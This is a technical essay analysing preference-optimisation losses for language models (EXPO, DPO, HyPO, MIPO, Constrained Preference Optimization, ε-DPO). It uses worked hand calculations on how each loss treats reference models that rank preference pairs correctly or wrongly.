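With only two responses, the compositional loss also produces a weighted average, (0.7 + λ · p_ref)/(1 + λ), so it gives the same result at λ = 0.25. The table compares several settings with DPO, using figures calculated from the formulas, not published results. The last column gives DPO's probability on the strong prompt when β is chosen to produce the same result on the weak prompt.

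| λ, regression | λ, compositional | Weak prompt | Strong prompt | Strong prompt under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.845 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.7 | 0.899 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.927 |

The bottom row shows that the strong prompt does not need the reference model to protect it. At λ = 0, neither loss uses the reference model, and the strong prompt still ends at 0.7 because that is the human rate. If the human rates were known exactly, there would be no reason to choose any other λ. The reference model helps when the data are incomplete, either because each pair has few labels or because nobody compared some of the responses.

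The two losses behave differently when some responses are unlabelled, a case the proof does not address. Suppose labellers compare only coffee and tea. A policy that suggests coffee 20% of the time, tea 10% and cocoa 70% still favours coffee over tea by two to one, so it minimises the regression loss as well as the correct policy. The compositional loss rules this policy out for any λ above zero, because its unsupervised term covers all the reference model's responses. The regression loss has a unique minimum on this prompt only if the comparisons link all three drinks. Otherwise, the correct policy is still a minimiser, but training could end at another one.

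Hu and colleagues also prove that both losses meet the strong interpolation criterion, which no loss in the DPO family can meet. When λ is close to zero, the compositional loss reduces to its supervised term and the policy approaches π*. When λ is very large, the unsupervised term dominates and the policy approaches the reference model. The regression loss gives the same two policies at λ = 0 and λ = 1.

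These losses protect a reference model only if its preference rates are right. The 2024 paper introduced its target more loosely, as a policy that ranks each pair of responses the way people do, but the proof requires the exact rates that the 2025 paper specifies. A reference model that suggested coffee rather than tea 99% of the time would rank the two correctly, but the regression loss at λ = 0.2 would still cut that rate to about 73%.

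That may be an improvement for drinks, but it can do harm on a factual question. Suppose the reference model answers correctly 99% of the time, while only 80% of labellers recognise the correct answer. The regression target at λ = 0.2 is then 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.84, so training would raise the model's error rate from 1% to about 16%. DPO would instead raise the correct answer's probability, since most labellers prefer it. If a developer judges the reference model by accuracy, EXPO could therefore do more damage than DPO on prompts where that model is strong.

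### The published simulations

Hu and colleagues tested the proofs on policies small enough to train to convergence. Each policy had one adjustable number per response, and a softmax converted these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. The labels came from known preference rates, so they could measure the distance to the correct policy exactly. They compared the compositional EXPO loss with DPO, IPO and f-DPO (using the Jensen–Shannon divergence), and report that the regression loss converged similarly.

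In the interpolation test, one prompt had three responses, with target probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reference model gave them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The researchers varied the regularisation weight, which is λ for EXPO and β for the other methods. At 0.00001, EXPO converged to the target, while the other three put nearly all their probability on the most preferred response. At 100, every method stayed at the reference model. As the weight increased between these values, only EXPO moved smoothly from the target to the reference model.

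A weight of 0.00001 is far below the values developers use for DPO, and the contrast is much smaller at ordinary settings. At β = 1, DPO's exact optimum is the product of the reference and target probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, which gives about 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05. This is close to the target because the reference model is fairly close to uniform, and β = 1 gives an exact match when the reference is uniform. But developers couldn't tell from the loss in advance that β = 1 was the value to pick.

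The preservation test used the drink and trip prompts, with a reference model that matches the target on the drink prompt but suggests the beach too often on the trip prompt. Training used both prompts equally, and the researchers again varied the regularisation weight. On the drink prompt, DPO, IPO and f-DPO moved further from the target as the weight fell, while EXPO stayed at the target for every weight. EXPO also improved on the reference model for the trip prompt over a broad range of weights.

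The result for trips can be checked by hand using total variation, the amount of probability that must move between responses to turn one policy into the other. The reference model is 0.2 away from the target, because 0.2 has to move from the beach to the mountains. DPO multiplies the probabilities of these two equally liked responses by the same factor, t, which keeps them at 3:1 for every β. Since they are also the two best responses, t is at least 1. The beach then has probability 0.6t, and the distance from the target is 0.6t − 0.4, which is 0.2 when t = 1 and grows as t rises.

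| Policy for the trip prompt | Beach | Museum | Mountains | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| DPO, β near zero | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| EXPO regression, λ = 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

These figures are hand calculations too, and the EXPO row assumes the same number of comparisons for each pair. DPO gets no closer to the target at any β. The same holds for IPO and f-DPO, which also multiply the probabilities of equally good responses by a common factor.

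The example favours EXPO because the tie prevented the competing methods from improving the weak prompt at all. It therefore doesn't show the trade-off in the theorem, where a DPO-like loss can improve the weak prompt only by damaging the strong one. A fairer test would use a reference model whose error DPO can correct. If the model gave the beach 0.2, the museum 0.6 and the mountains 0.2, DPO would match the trip target exactly with β at about 0.39, but the same β would raise coffee from 0.6 to about 0.92 on the drink prompt. EXPO's regression loss at λ = 0.2 would end 0.06 from the trip target and leave the drink prompt unchanged. EXPO would still be the only selective method, but DPO would do better on the weak prompt.

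The simulation was also easy for EXPO because the policy had three separate parameters for each of the two prompts, so learning about trips could not affect drinks. In a language model, prompts share parameters. If training in the two-response example could adjust only one bias towards a, shared by both prompts, the regression loss at λ = 0.2 would settle at about 0.86 on the strong prompt and 0.54 on the weak one. The simulation confirms the algebra, but it does not test interference between prompts, which is how fine-tuning usually damages a network.

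### One label per pair

EXPO's guarantee depends on the human rate, and the proof that labels can replace that rate depends on averaging over many labels. Hu and colleagues say that datasets with one label per pair limit their result about DPO, but such datasets also limit the results about EXPO.

On the strong prompt of the two-prompt example, the regression target at λ = 0.2 depends on which label the dataset happens to contain:

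label for a: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.94,
label for b: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.14.

The target is 0.94 in 70% of cases and 0.14 in the other 30%, so its average is 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.70, which equals the reference model's probability. A model that memorises its label ends at 0.94 or 0.14 instead, so it does not preserve the original behaviour. This calculation, like the others in this subsection, is not in the papers.

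The reference model keeps some influence, depending on the settings, whereas it has none at DPO's minimum. Hu and colleagues used λ = 0.2 for the regression loss and β = 0.1 for IPO when they trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At those values, IPO's minimum on the strong prompt would be about 0.997 after a label for a and 0.015 after a label for b, so EXPO stays closer to 0.7. But with λ = 0.01, which they used on IMDb film reviews, EXPO would end at 0.997 or 0.007.

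In practice, sampling from the reference model adds a second source of noise to the compositional loss. In their 2024 experiments, Hu and colleagues used one sampled response per prompt to represent the reference model in the unsupervised term. A model that memorised both the label and the sample would lose the reference model's spread of answers altogether. At λ = 0.25, it would give a with probability 1 if the label and sample both favoured a, and 0 if both favoured b. If they disagreed, the probability would be 0.8 when the label favoured a and 0.2 when it favoured b. The average over all four cases is again 0.7.

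Collecting more labels for each pair reduces the error slowly. With ten independent labels on the strong prompt, the regression target at λ = 0.2 would typically miss 0.7 by about 0.12. With a hundred, it would typically miss by about 0.04, but few developers would pay for that many labels on one pair.

The model can instead average over similar prompts. For example, ten differently worded requests for a drink might each have one label, with seven favouring a and three favouring b. A model that treats the requests alike fits the labels best by giving a a probability of 0.7 on all ten. A model that distinguishes them can fit seven with a probability of 0.94 and three with 0.14. The mean is 0.7 in both cases, so an evaluation that reported only the mean would show perfect preservation even if the probability had changed on every prompt.

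*Beyond RLHF* gives a theorem about when this averaging succeeds. It concerns the policy that minimises the supervised term alone, trained on n independently drawn pairs with one label each. With high probability, the KL divergence of that policy from the target, averaged over prompts, is at most a constant times

(C/γ²) · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

|Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and C is larger when the labelled responses cover the target policy's responses poorly. The theorem assumes that the target is among the policies the model can represent. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n even though no pair has more than one label.

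The bound shrinks with more data only if log |Π| grows more slowly than the number of prompts, n. A model that could fit any pattern of labels on n prompts would need at least 2ⁿ policies, so log |Π| would grow at least as fast as n and the bound would stop shrinking. The theorem therefore covers a model that generalises across prompts, but not one that memorises them. Hu and colleagues trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness data for a single pass, which gives the model little chance to memorise labels, but their proofs assume fully minimised losses and do not describe the model after a single pass.

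### Matching preference rates in long responses

The examples so far use single-item responses such as "coffee", but in real text every extra token lowers a response's probability. Suppose that b is much like a but twenty tokens longer, and that the reference model gives each extra token a probability of 0.6. The reference model then produces a about 27,000 times as often as b. If 70% of people prefer a, the preference-matching policy would produce a only 2.3 times as often as b.

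By EXPO's standard, the reference model is badly wrong on this prompt, even though a user might find nothing wrong with either answer. The supervised term would keep raising the probability of b relative to a until their ratio had changed by a factor of nearly 12,000. A loss that matches whole-response rates therefore treats the reference model as weak on any prompt where differences in length outweigh people's preferences in this way. The preservation proof is still correct, but it does not cover such prompts.

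The regression loss, by contrast, leaves the model almost unchanged on such a pair, because its gradient contains the factor p_θ(1 − p_θ), which is close to zero when the policy strongly favours either response. If the labeller chooses b, the push towards b at λ = 0.2 is more than 3,000 times weaker than it would be if the model had started with even odds. This is unrelated to whether the reference model is good, since the push would be just as weak if a were a terrible answer that the model strongly favoured. The bounded quantities that make the regression loss stable also make it slow to correct confident errors.

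The power γ in *Beyond RLHF* partly fixes this problem. Raising the response probabilities to a power of about 0.083 turns the ratio of 27,000:1 into 7:3, so the reference model would count as correct on this pair. Hu and colleagues mention that future work could add a related adjustment to EXPO, dividing log-probabilities by response length.

Either adjustment changes what the loss preserves. With γ = 0.083, the target policy still produces a 27,000 times as often as b, so a 70% preference no longer means that the model gives the other answer 30% of the time. The target moves towards always giving the preferred response, the loss of variety that Hu and colleagues set out to avoid. A small γ also needs more data, because the bound in *Beyond RLHF* grows with 1/γ², which is about 145 at γ = 0.083.

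Matching rates string by string also ignores that different strings can give the same answer, and no choice of γ fixes this. People who ask for a drink recommendation care whether the answer is coffee or tea. Suppose there were one natural way to recommend coffee and a thousand ways to recommend tea, and that people preferred the coffee answer to each tea answer by two to one. The preference-matching policy would give each tea answer half the probability of the coffee answer, so the tea answers together would be 500 times as common as coffee, although people prefer coffee. To match preferences over drinks, a loss would have to add up the probabilities of all responses that recommend the same drink, and neither EXPO loss does this.

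## Analysis of pairs the reference model ranks wrongly

A selective method also has to move the policy far enough where the reference model is weak. Several recent methods measure weakness pair by pair, using the sign of the reference margin, which is negative when the reference model favours the rejected response. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* argues that DPO's updates shrink too early on such pairs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, go further and argue that DPO stops optimising the same objective as RLHF.

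### The weight DPO gives each pair

As before, let s be the policy margin minus the reference margin, so that DPO's loss on one pair is −log σ(βs). The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and the reference margin does not depend on the weights being trained. The chain rule therefore gives

gradient of the loss = −β · σ(−βs) · gradient of the policy margin.

Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so each update raises the policy margin, with weight σ(−βs). *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives the same derivation and shows that the weight falls continuously from 1/2 as s grows from 0. When βs is well above zero, the weight is close to exp(−βs).

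*Beyond Pairwise* (2025) repeats a common description of this formula, that pairs get a "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong". This estimate is relative to the reference model, so it counts as wrong only if the policy favours the chosen response less than the reference model did, regardless of how the policy itself ranks the pair.

*Mitigating Mismatch* gives an example with β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1. The reference model is about 20 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one, and the policy is still 2.7 times as likely to. But s is already 2, so the weight has fallen to about 0.12. The paper calls this premature satisfaction. The update shrinks because the policy ranks the pair better than the reference model does, even though it still ranks the pair wrongly. The table follows this pair through training under DPO and under a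 loss that leaves out the reference margin.

| Policy margin | DPO weight | Weight without the reference margin |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (start) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| −2 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

If each update moves the policy margin in proportion to its weight, DPO needs about 5.6 times as many updates as the other loss to raise this pair's margin from −3 to 0. It needs about 58 times as many if the margin starts at −6. These ratios come from integrating the weight formula, not from a training run.

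The delay depends on β times the size of the reference model's error. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the weight in the example would still be 0.45, and DPO would need only about 16% more updates. But whole responses can have much larger margins. With a reference margin of −47 and β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.009 by the time the policy gives both responses equal probability. At β = 0.01, it would be 0.38.

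The loss on a pair can fall substantially while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves that a policy corrects a wrongly ranked pair only once the pair's loss has fallen to −log σ(βc), where c is the size of the negative reference margin. In the example, the loss starts at 0.693 and has to reach 0.049. At a policy margin of −1, the loss has fallen by 82% to 0.127, but the ranking is still wrong.

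The same paper trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At its lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that its reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from widening the margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

### The conditional-equivalence theorem

Yang and colleagues start from the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). Taking the logarithm of the ratio between two responses gives

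optimal margin = reference margin + reward gap/β,

where the reward gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The optimal policy therefore prefers the chosen response only if

reference margin > −(reward gap)/β.

According to the theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this inequality holds for every pair in the data. Yang and colleagues say that where it fails, RLHF finds the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, while DPO optimises only for an advantage over the reference model.

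Yang and colleagues also define an "undesirable solution space", the set of policies whose margin on a pair is negative but higher than the reference margin. In the example, it contains every policy with a margin between −3 and 0. DPO's loss falls as a policy's margin rises through this region, but the updates weaken as the margin approaches zero, so they warn that training can get stuck there.

The warning about slow progress is sound, but it doesn't show that the objectives differ. DPO's derivation replaces the reward gap with β times the difference between the optimal margin and the reference margin, which is valid whatever the signs of the margins. Suppose 70% of people prefer the chosen response, so that the reward gap is 0.847. With a reference margin of −3 and β = 1, the optimal margin is −2.15. DPO's formula then gives σ(−2.15 + 3) = 0.7, the correct preference rate, even though the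 optimal policy gives the other response a higher probability.

Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the substitution works for either sign, and say they need the condition only for the objectives to be equivalent. They also accept that RLHF's optimum can prefer the rejected response. Whenever their inequality fails strictly, that optimum lies inside the undesirable solution space, because its margin is negative but above the reference margin. A policy in that space may therefore be the RLHF optimum itself.

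### Whether the two methods have different targets

The two halves of the theorem's proof treat the labels differently. To show that the methods agree when the inequality holds, Yang and colleagues assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry rates, with some people choosing each response. DPO's loss is then lowest at the RLHF optimum. To show that the methods disagree when the inequality fails, they count only labels in favour of the chosen response. DPO's loss then falls when the policy's margin rises slightly above its value at the RLHF optimum.

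With one-sided labels, DPO's loss falls by the same amount whether or not the inequality holds. For the same 70% preference and β = 1, raising the margin by 1 from the RLHF optimum lowers the loss by 0.21 whether the reference margin is −3 or +0.85, because the reference margin cancels out. The disagreement comes from the switch to one-sided labels, which leave DPO without a finite minimum on any pair.

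Even then, the comparison is uneven, because RLHF uses the true reward gap while DPO trains on labels that imply an infinite one. An unconstrained reward model fitted to the same labels would also learn an ever larger gap, and the RLHF optimum would shift accordingly. If DPO reached its one-sided minimum, the model would always give the chosen response, so this difference between the methods cannot explain why trained models keep ranking pairs wrongly.

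*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses DPO with labels in both directions for each pair. It shows that DPO finds the preference rates closest to the true ones among those the network can express, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the network can express the true rewards, DPO produces the RLHF policy. The proof holds for any sign or size of the reference margin.

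In their analysis, DPO and RLHF give different results when the network is too limited. They construct a case with three responses, with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a reference model that gives each the same probability. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities for the responses are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, in the same order. Nearly all the comparisons are between the responses with rewards 2 and 1. People usually prefer the one with reward 2, so DPO raises θ, which necessarily lowers the probability of the best response. At β = 10, a hand calculation using only the dominant comparison gives the best response a probability of about 0.30 and an average reward of 1.97, down from 2. RLHF would lower θ and raise the best response's probability to about 0.35.

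Every reference margin in this example is zero, so the inequality of Yang and colleagues holds for every pair, yet DPO and RLHF still differ. The inequality identifies the pairs that the shared optimum ranks wrongly, but this example shows that it does not separate cases where the two methods agree from cases where they differ.

This also changes what premature satisfaction means when people disagree. In the example with margins of −3 and −1, suppose 70% prefer the chosen response. The labels in its favour push the policy margin up with a total weight of 0.7 × 0.12, or 0.08, while the opposing labels push it down with 0.3 × 0.88, or 0.26. DPO therefore moves the margin from −1 back towards its target of −2.15. The upward push is weak because the policy has already passed that target. The target would be positive only if more than 95% of people preferred the chosen response.

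Lowering β below about 0.28 would make the optimal margin positive and correct the ranking, but it would also bring back the damage to strong prompts.

It is harder to establish how much of the misranking in trained models comes from the target and how much from slow training. *Preference Learning Algorithms* calculated how accurately the exact optimum would rank pairs, using four human votes per pair and values of β from 0.01 to 10. For four open models, the median estimates ranged from 93% to 99%, while the measured accuracies were 40% to 42%. This would mean that training causes most of the misranking, but the estimates look too high. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote, which the paper counts as 99.9%, only doubles the odds of the chosen response. Yet the lowest estimate for Zephyr-7B-DPO is 90%, although the model it was trained from ranked only about 42% of pairs correctly. For that estimate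 to be right, about half of all pairs would have to start within a factor of two of even odds, which is implausible for whole responses.

The Pythia result is better evidence that DPO corrects wrong rankings slowly. With one label per pair, DPO's unconstrained minimum ranks every training pair correctly, so the optimum cannot explain why some pairs stayed wrongly ranked.

### How many pairs have negative margins

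Negative margins are common even when the reference model has had preference training. *Mitigating Mismatch* measured margins on the training split of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the raw model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one trained further with the reference-free method SimPO. Better training shifted the margins upwards, but about 45% were still negative for the SimPO version. Using a stronger reference model therefore still leaves a large share of pairs with negative margins.

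Yang and colleagues found a similar share in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, where 45.5% of pairs violated their inequality at β = 0.1. The reference margins had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the average correction from the reward (the reward gap divided by β) was only 0.20, so the RLHF optimum keeps almost all of the reference model's rankings.

However, the size of that correction is doubtful. It implies an average reward gap of 0.02, which on the Bradley–Terry scale would mean that people choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time. The reward scores were probably on a narrower scale. If people chose the preferred response 70% of the time, the correction would be 8.5 at β = 0.1. About 39% of pairs would then violate the inequality if the margins followed a normal distribution, compared with about 3% at β = 0.01. These rough estimates show that the 45.5% figure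 depends on both the reward scale and β.

Some negative margins are also unavoidable when people disagree, as with the coffee–tea pairs that tea drinkers labelled.

### Response length and the reference margin

The standard deviation of 46.69 is large partly because every extra token lowers a response's log-probability. At an average of −0.5 per token, a response 93 tokens longer than the other response in its pair scores about 46.5 lower because of length alone.

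Length can even reverse the ranking. If a chosen response has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.45, and the rejected one has 200 tokens averaging −0.5, the model assigns the chosen response a higher probability per token. But the totals are −135 and −100, so the reference margin is −35. *Preference Learning Algorithms* notes that chosen responses are usually longer, which biases margins downwards across a whole dataset.

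The paper reports ranking accuracy for 14 open models, first using whole-response probabilities and then dividing each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. The table gives the range across the models.

| Dataset | Whole response | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness, test set | 45.5–46.7% | 49.5–52.9% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | 23.1–24.8% | 40.6–45.3% |
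| AlpacaFarm, validation set | 39.1–42.1% | 49.8–55.6% |

On the Anthropic data, GPT-2 ranked 46.0% of pairs correctly by whole-response probability, and Llama-2-7B, a much newer and stronger model, ranked 46.3%. A measure that barely distinguishes these two models is a poor guide to which prompts a model handles well. Both UltraFeedback measurements have the same weakness, because *Mitigating Mismatch* did not adjust its margins for length, and Yang and colleagues define theirs with whole-response probabilities.

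Length explains only part of the misranking, because accuracy after dividing by length is still close to 50% on two of these datasets and below 50% on the other. The adjusted score also no longer reflects how likely the model is to write a response, because the model generates text from the unadjusted probabilities. *Preference Learning Algorithms* points out that nobody yet knows how to sample from the adjusted ones.

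DPO's subtraction of the reference margin is useful here because the length penalty appears in both the policy margin and the reference margin, so it cancels at the start of training and the policy only has to improve on the pair. Under a loss that requires a positive policy margin, the policy would have to multiply the odds of the chosen response by more than 10¹⁵ on the pair with a margin of −35, although its token-by-token probabilities already favour that response. The HyPO and Constrained Preference Optimization losses both push harder on pairs with negative margins, so they have the same problem.

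Correcting more rankings does not reliably produce better answers either. In the Pythia experiments, ranking accuracy and GPT-4-judged win rate rose together early in training. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

A negative margin can also mean that the label is wrong and the reference model's ranking is right. *Mitigating Mismatch* acknowledges that a stronger update may amplify the label error on such pairs. DPO's fading weight helps preserve the reference model's correct ranking there.

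## Losses that follow the reference model only where it ranks a pair correctly

DPO measures progress on every pair relative to the reference model's margin, even when that margin is negative and training should reverse the ranking. Several newer losses use the reference margin only where it is positive. The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, and they could in principle be selective.

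Some of these methods share an abbreviation with another method. CPO can mean Constrained Preference Optimization, discussed here, or Contrastive Preference Optimization, an older method without a reference model. HyPO is short for Hybrid-DPO here, but it also names a method that combines stored comparisons with fresh samples from the policy. DPOP can mean the greedy-answer penalty described below or DPO-Positive, which penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability.

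### HyPO and MIPO

HyPO, the method of *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, replaces a negative reference margin with zero:

HyPO loss = −log σ(β · (policy margin − max(0, reference margin))).

When the reference model ranks the pair correctly, this loss is the same as the DPO loss. When it ranks the pair wrongly, the loss omits the reference margin, so the update stays strong until the policy ranks the pair correctly. For the earlier pair with a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1, this change raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73 and removes the premature satisfaction.

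Jang (2024), in *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)*, had proposed a smooth version of the same idea. MIPO judges the reference model by its margin per token:

K = log π_ref(y_w|x)/|y_w| − log π_ref(y_l|x)/|y_l|,

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. With f for the same quantity under the policy in training,

MIPO loss = −log σ(β · (f − log(1 + e^K))).

When K is large, log(1 + e^K) is close to K, and the loss approaches DPO's loss with per-token margins. When K is very negative, it is close to zero, and the reference model has almost no effect on the loss. The table shows what each method subtracts from the policy margin, using one number for both kinds of margin.

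| Reference margin | DPO | HyPO | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.05 |

HyPO is therefore the hard-edged form of MIPO without length averaging. *Mitigating Mismatch* also gives a smooth form of its own,

(1/α) · log(1 + exp(α · reference margin)),

which is MIPO's term when α = 1 and approaches HyPO's as α grows.

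Length averaging matters more than the shape of the curve. The earlier pair with responses of 300 and 200 tokens has a reference margin of −35, so HyPO treats it as wrongly ranked and gives it a starting weight of 0.97 at β = 0.1. MIPO's length-averaged margin, K, is +0.05 for the same pair, so MIPO treats it as correctly ranked, though barely. *Mitigating Mismatch* leaves out length averaging because the results of length averaging depend heavily on other settings.

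Jang acknowledges a weakness in K. When two responses differ only slightly in quality, a good model should give them similar probabilities, so K is close to zero even though the reference model needs no correction. Jang also notes that other functions with the same two limits might work, but did not test them.

### Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues change the RLHF objective itself. They add a bonus for ranking the recorded pairs correctly:

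expected reward − β · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) + c · average policy margin,

where c sets the strength of the bonus. The derivative of log π is 1/π, so the condition for an optimum contains the reciprocals of the optimal policy's probabilities. These are unknown during training, and Yang and colleagues substitute the reference model's. The resulting loss is

−log σ(β · (policy margin − reference margin) − c · [1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

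They prove that a large enough c makes every optimal margin positive, and the worst-ranked pair in the dataset determines how large c must be.

Swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves the extra term unchanged, so a pair the reference model ranks correctly and one it ranks wrongly can get the same extra push. The term is large when both responses are unlikely and small when both are likely.

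The formula is hard to use literally on long responses. If the two responses have log-probabilities of −135 and −100, the reciprocals of their probabilities add up to about 10⁵⁸. At c = 0.25, the value in the paper's main experiments, the weight on such a pair would be 1 throughout training. With per-token probabilities of about 0.6, the extra term would be about 0.8 for nearly every pair, so it would be nearly constant. Yang and colleagues replace it with a constant, 2c, when they interpret the method as a ranking loss.

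A second version, which they call E-CPOC, does depend on the ranking. It requires every policy margin to exceed a minimum m. With x for the reference margin and τ for a smoothness setting, its loss subtracts

x + (1/τ) · log(1 + exp(τ(m − x))) = m + (1/τ) · log(1 + exp(τ(x − m)))

from the policy margin. The right-hand side never falls below m. At m = 0 it is the smooth form of HyPO, and at τ = 1 it is also MIPO's term without length averaging. Different derivations thus lead to the same curve.

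The value of m determines whether E-CPOC still follows the reference model on pairs that model ranks correctly. The guarantee holds for any positive m, but Yang and colleagues recommend making it at least as large as the magnitude of the most negative reference margin in the data. If the margins were normally distributed with the standard deviation they measured, 46.69, the worst of 60,000 pairs would have a margin of about −190. Setting m to 190 would put almost every pair below the minimum, including most of those the reference model ranks correctly, and the loss would push hard on all of them. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested E-CPOC in training.

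Both guarantees also treat the chosen response as fixed. If seven people choose a and three choose b, no policy can give a positive margin both to a over b and to b over a.

### Adjusting β for each pair

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's loss and vary β instead. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the policy margin on each pair would change if β were slightly smaller or larger:

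smaller β = β/(1 + ε), larger β = β/(1 − ε).

Training a separate model at each value would cost too much. But the exact RLHF optimum moves away from the reference model in proportion to 1/β, so a policy for a nearby β can be estimated by stretching or shrinking the distance already travelled. The method does this with logits, the raw scores that a network gives each possible next token. For the smaller β it uses

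(1 + ε) · policy logits − ε · reference logits,

and for the larger β

(1 − ε) · policy logits + ε · reference logits.

DPO already computes both sets of logits, so the estimates need no extra passes through the network.

If the estimated margin falls steadily from the smaller β to the larger one, ε-DPO uses the smaller β for that pair. If the margin rises steadily, it uses the larger β. Otherwise, it keeps β unchanged. ε-DPO starts the next batch with the average of the chosen values.

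This rule changes β according to the direction of training on a pair, regardless of how good the reference model is. At the first step, all the estimated margins on a pair are equal, so no pair's β changes. For single-token responses, the estimate adds or subtracts ε times the difference between the policy margin and the reference margin. β then falls on pairs where the policy has moved towards the chosen response, even if the reference model ranked them correctly, and rises on pairs where the policy has moved away from it, even if the reference model ranked them wrongly.

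A larger β keeps the optimum closer to the reference model, but it also multiplies the gradient. Lee and colleagues found that the pairs for which their rule would raise β had smaller reward margins on average, meaning the policy was less confident about them. They interpret the larger β as a stronger training signal on confusing pairs. The earlier β-DPO method instead raises β when the margins in a batch are large.

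β may differ less between pairs than it changes for all of them during training. Suppose ε is 0.01, and in every batch 60% of pairs get the smaller β and 20% get the larger one. No two pairs in a batch would differ in β by more than about 2%. But the shared β would halve every 176 steps, and one pass through 61,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 480 steps. In such a run, ε-DPO would mostly act as a schedule that weakens the penalty for all pairs.

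### Penalising the reference model's own answer

A preference pair often contains text from other models, so correcting its ranking may not affect what the reference model would write itself. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds that missing answer to the loss. Before training, the reference model generates one response to each prompt by greedy decoding, taking its most probable token at every step. The loss for a pair is then

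DPO loss + c · max(0, −policy margin) · penalty,

where c is again a strength setting. The penalty rises with the policy's probability of the greedy answer. In the version that worked best, it is

−(2/b) · log σ(−b · average log-probability per token − g),

where b and g are constants.

The factor max(0, −policy margin) is zero when the policy ranks the pair correctly, which leaves ordinary DPO. When the policy ranks the pair wrongly, the penalty grows with the size of the error. Training treats the factor as a constant at each step, so it cannot reduce the loss by changing the factor directly. At the start, the penalty applies to exactly the pairs the reference model ranks wrongly, and it stops applying to a pair once the policy ranks that pair correctly.

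A wrong ranking of two other responses is weak evidence that the greedy answer is bad. For example, the pair's margin of −35 is negative only because of length, yet the greedy answer to that prompt would receive a penalty weighted by 35. Sun leaves open how to tell greedy answers that need correction from acceptable ones that training should preserve.

### HyPO on the strong and weak prompts

In the two-prompt example, the labels favour a 70% of the time on both prompts. On the strong prompt, a label for a has a reference margin of 0.847. A label for b has −0.847, which HyPO raises to zero. With L for the policy's log-odds of a, the average loss is

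strong prompt: −0.7 log σ(β(L − 0.847)) − 0.3 log σ(−βL),
weak prompt: −0.7 log σ(βL) − 0.3 log σ(−β(L + 0.847)).

At β = 1, the first loss is lowest at L = 1.472 and the second at L = 0.625. The table converts these values to probabilities of a and adds other settings. All figures in this subsection are calculations from the formulas and do not come from the papers.

| β | Weak, DPO | Weak, HyPO | Strong, DPO | Strong, HyPO |
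|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

At β = 1, HyPO moves the weak prompt from 0.3 to about 0.65 and the strong prompt from 0.7 to about 0.81. It ends closer to the target than DPO does on both prompts, but it does not preserve the strong one.

HyPO cannot get both prompts right because the target log-odds are the same for both, but HyPO's two losses have different minima. Replacing L with L − 0.847 in the weak prompt's loss gives the strong prompt's loss, so the minima are 0.847 apart for any β. The reference model's log-odds on the two prompts are 1.69 apart. DPO leaves that gap unchanged, and HyPO halves it.

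The choice of β only determines how the remaining error is split between the two prompts. At β of about 0.79, the weak prompt reaches 0.7 exactly and the strong one ends at 0.845, compared with 0.927 for the DPO setting that gets the weak prompt right. As β becomes very large, the strong prompt returns to 0.7 and the weak one approaches 0.5. In that limit HyPO has the preservation property on this example, but it corrects only half of the weak prompt's error, while DPO corrects none of it.

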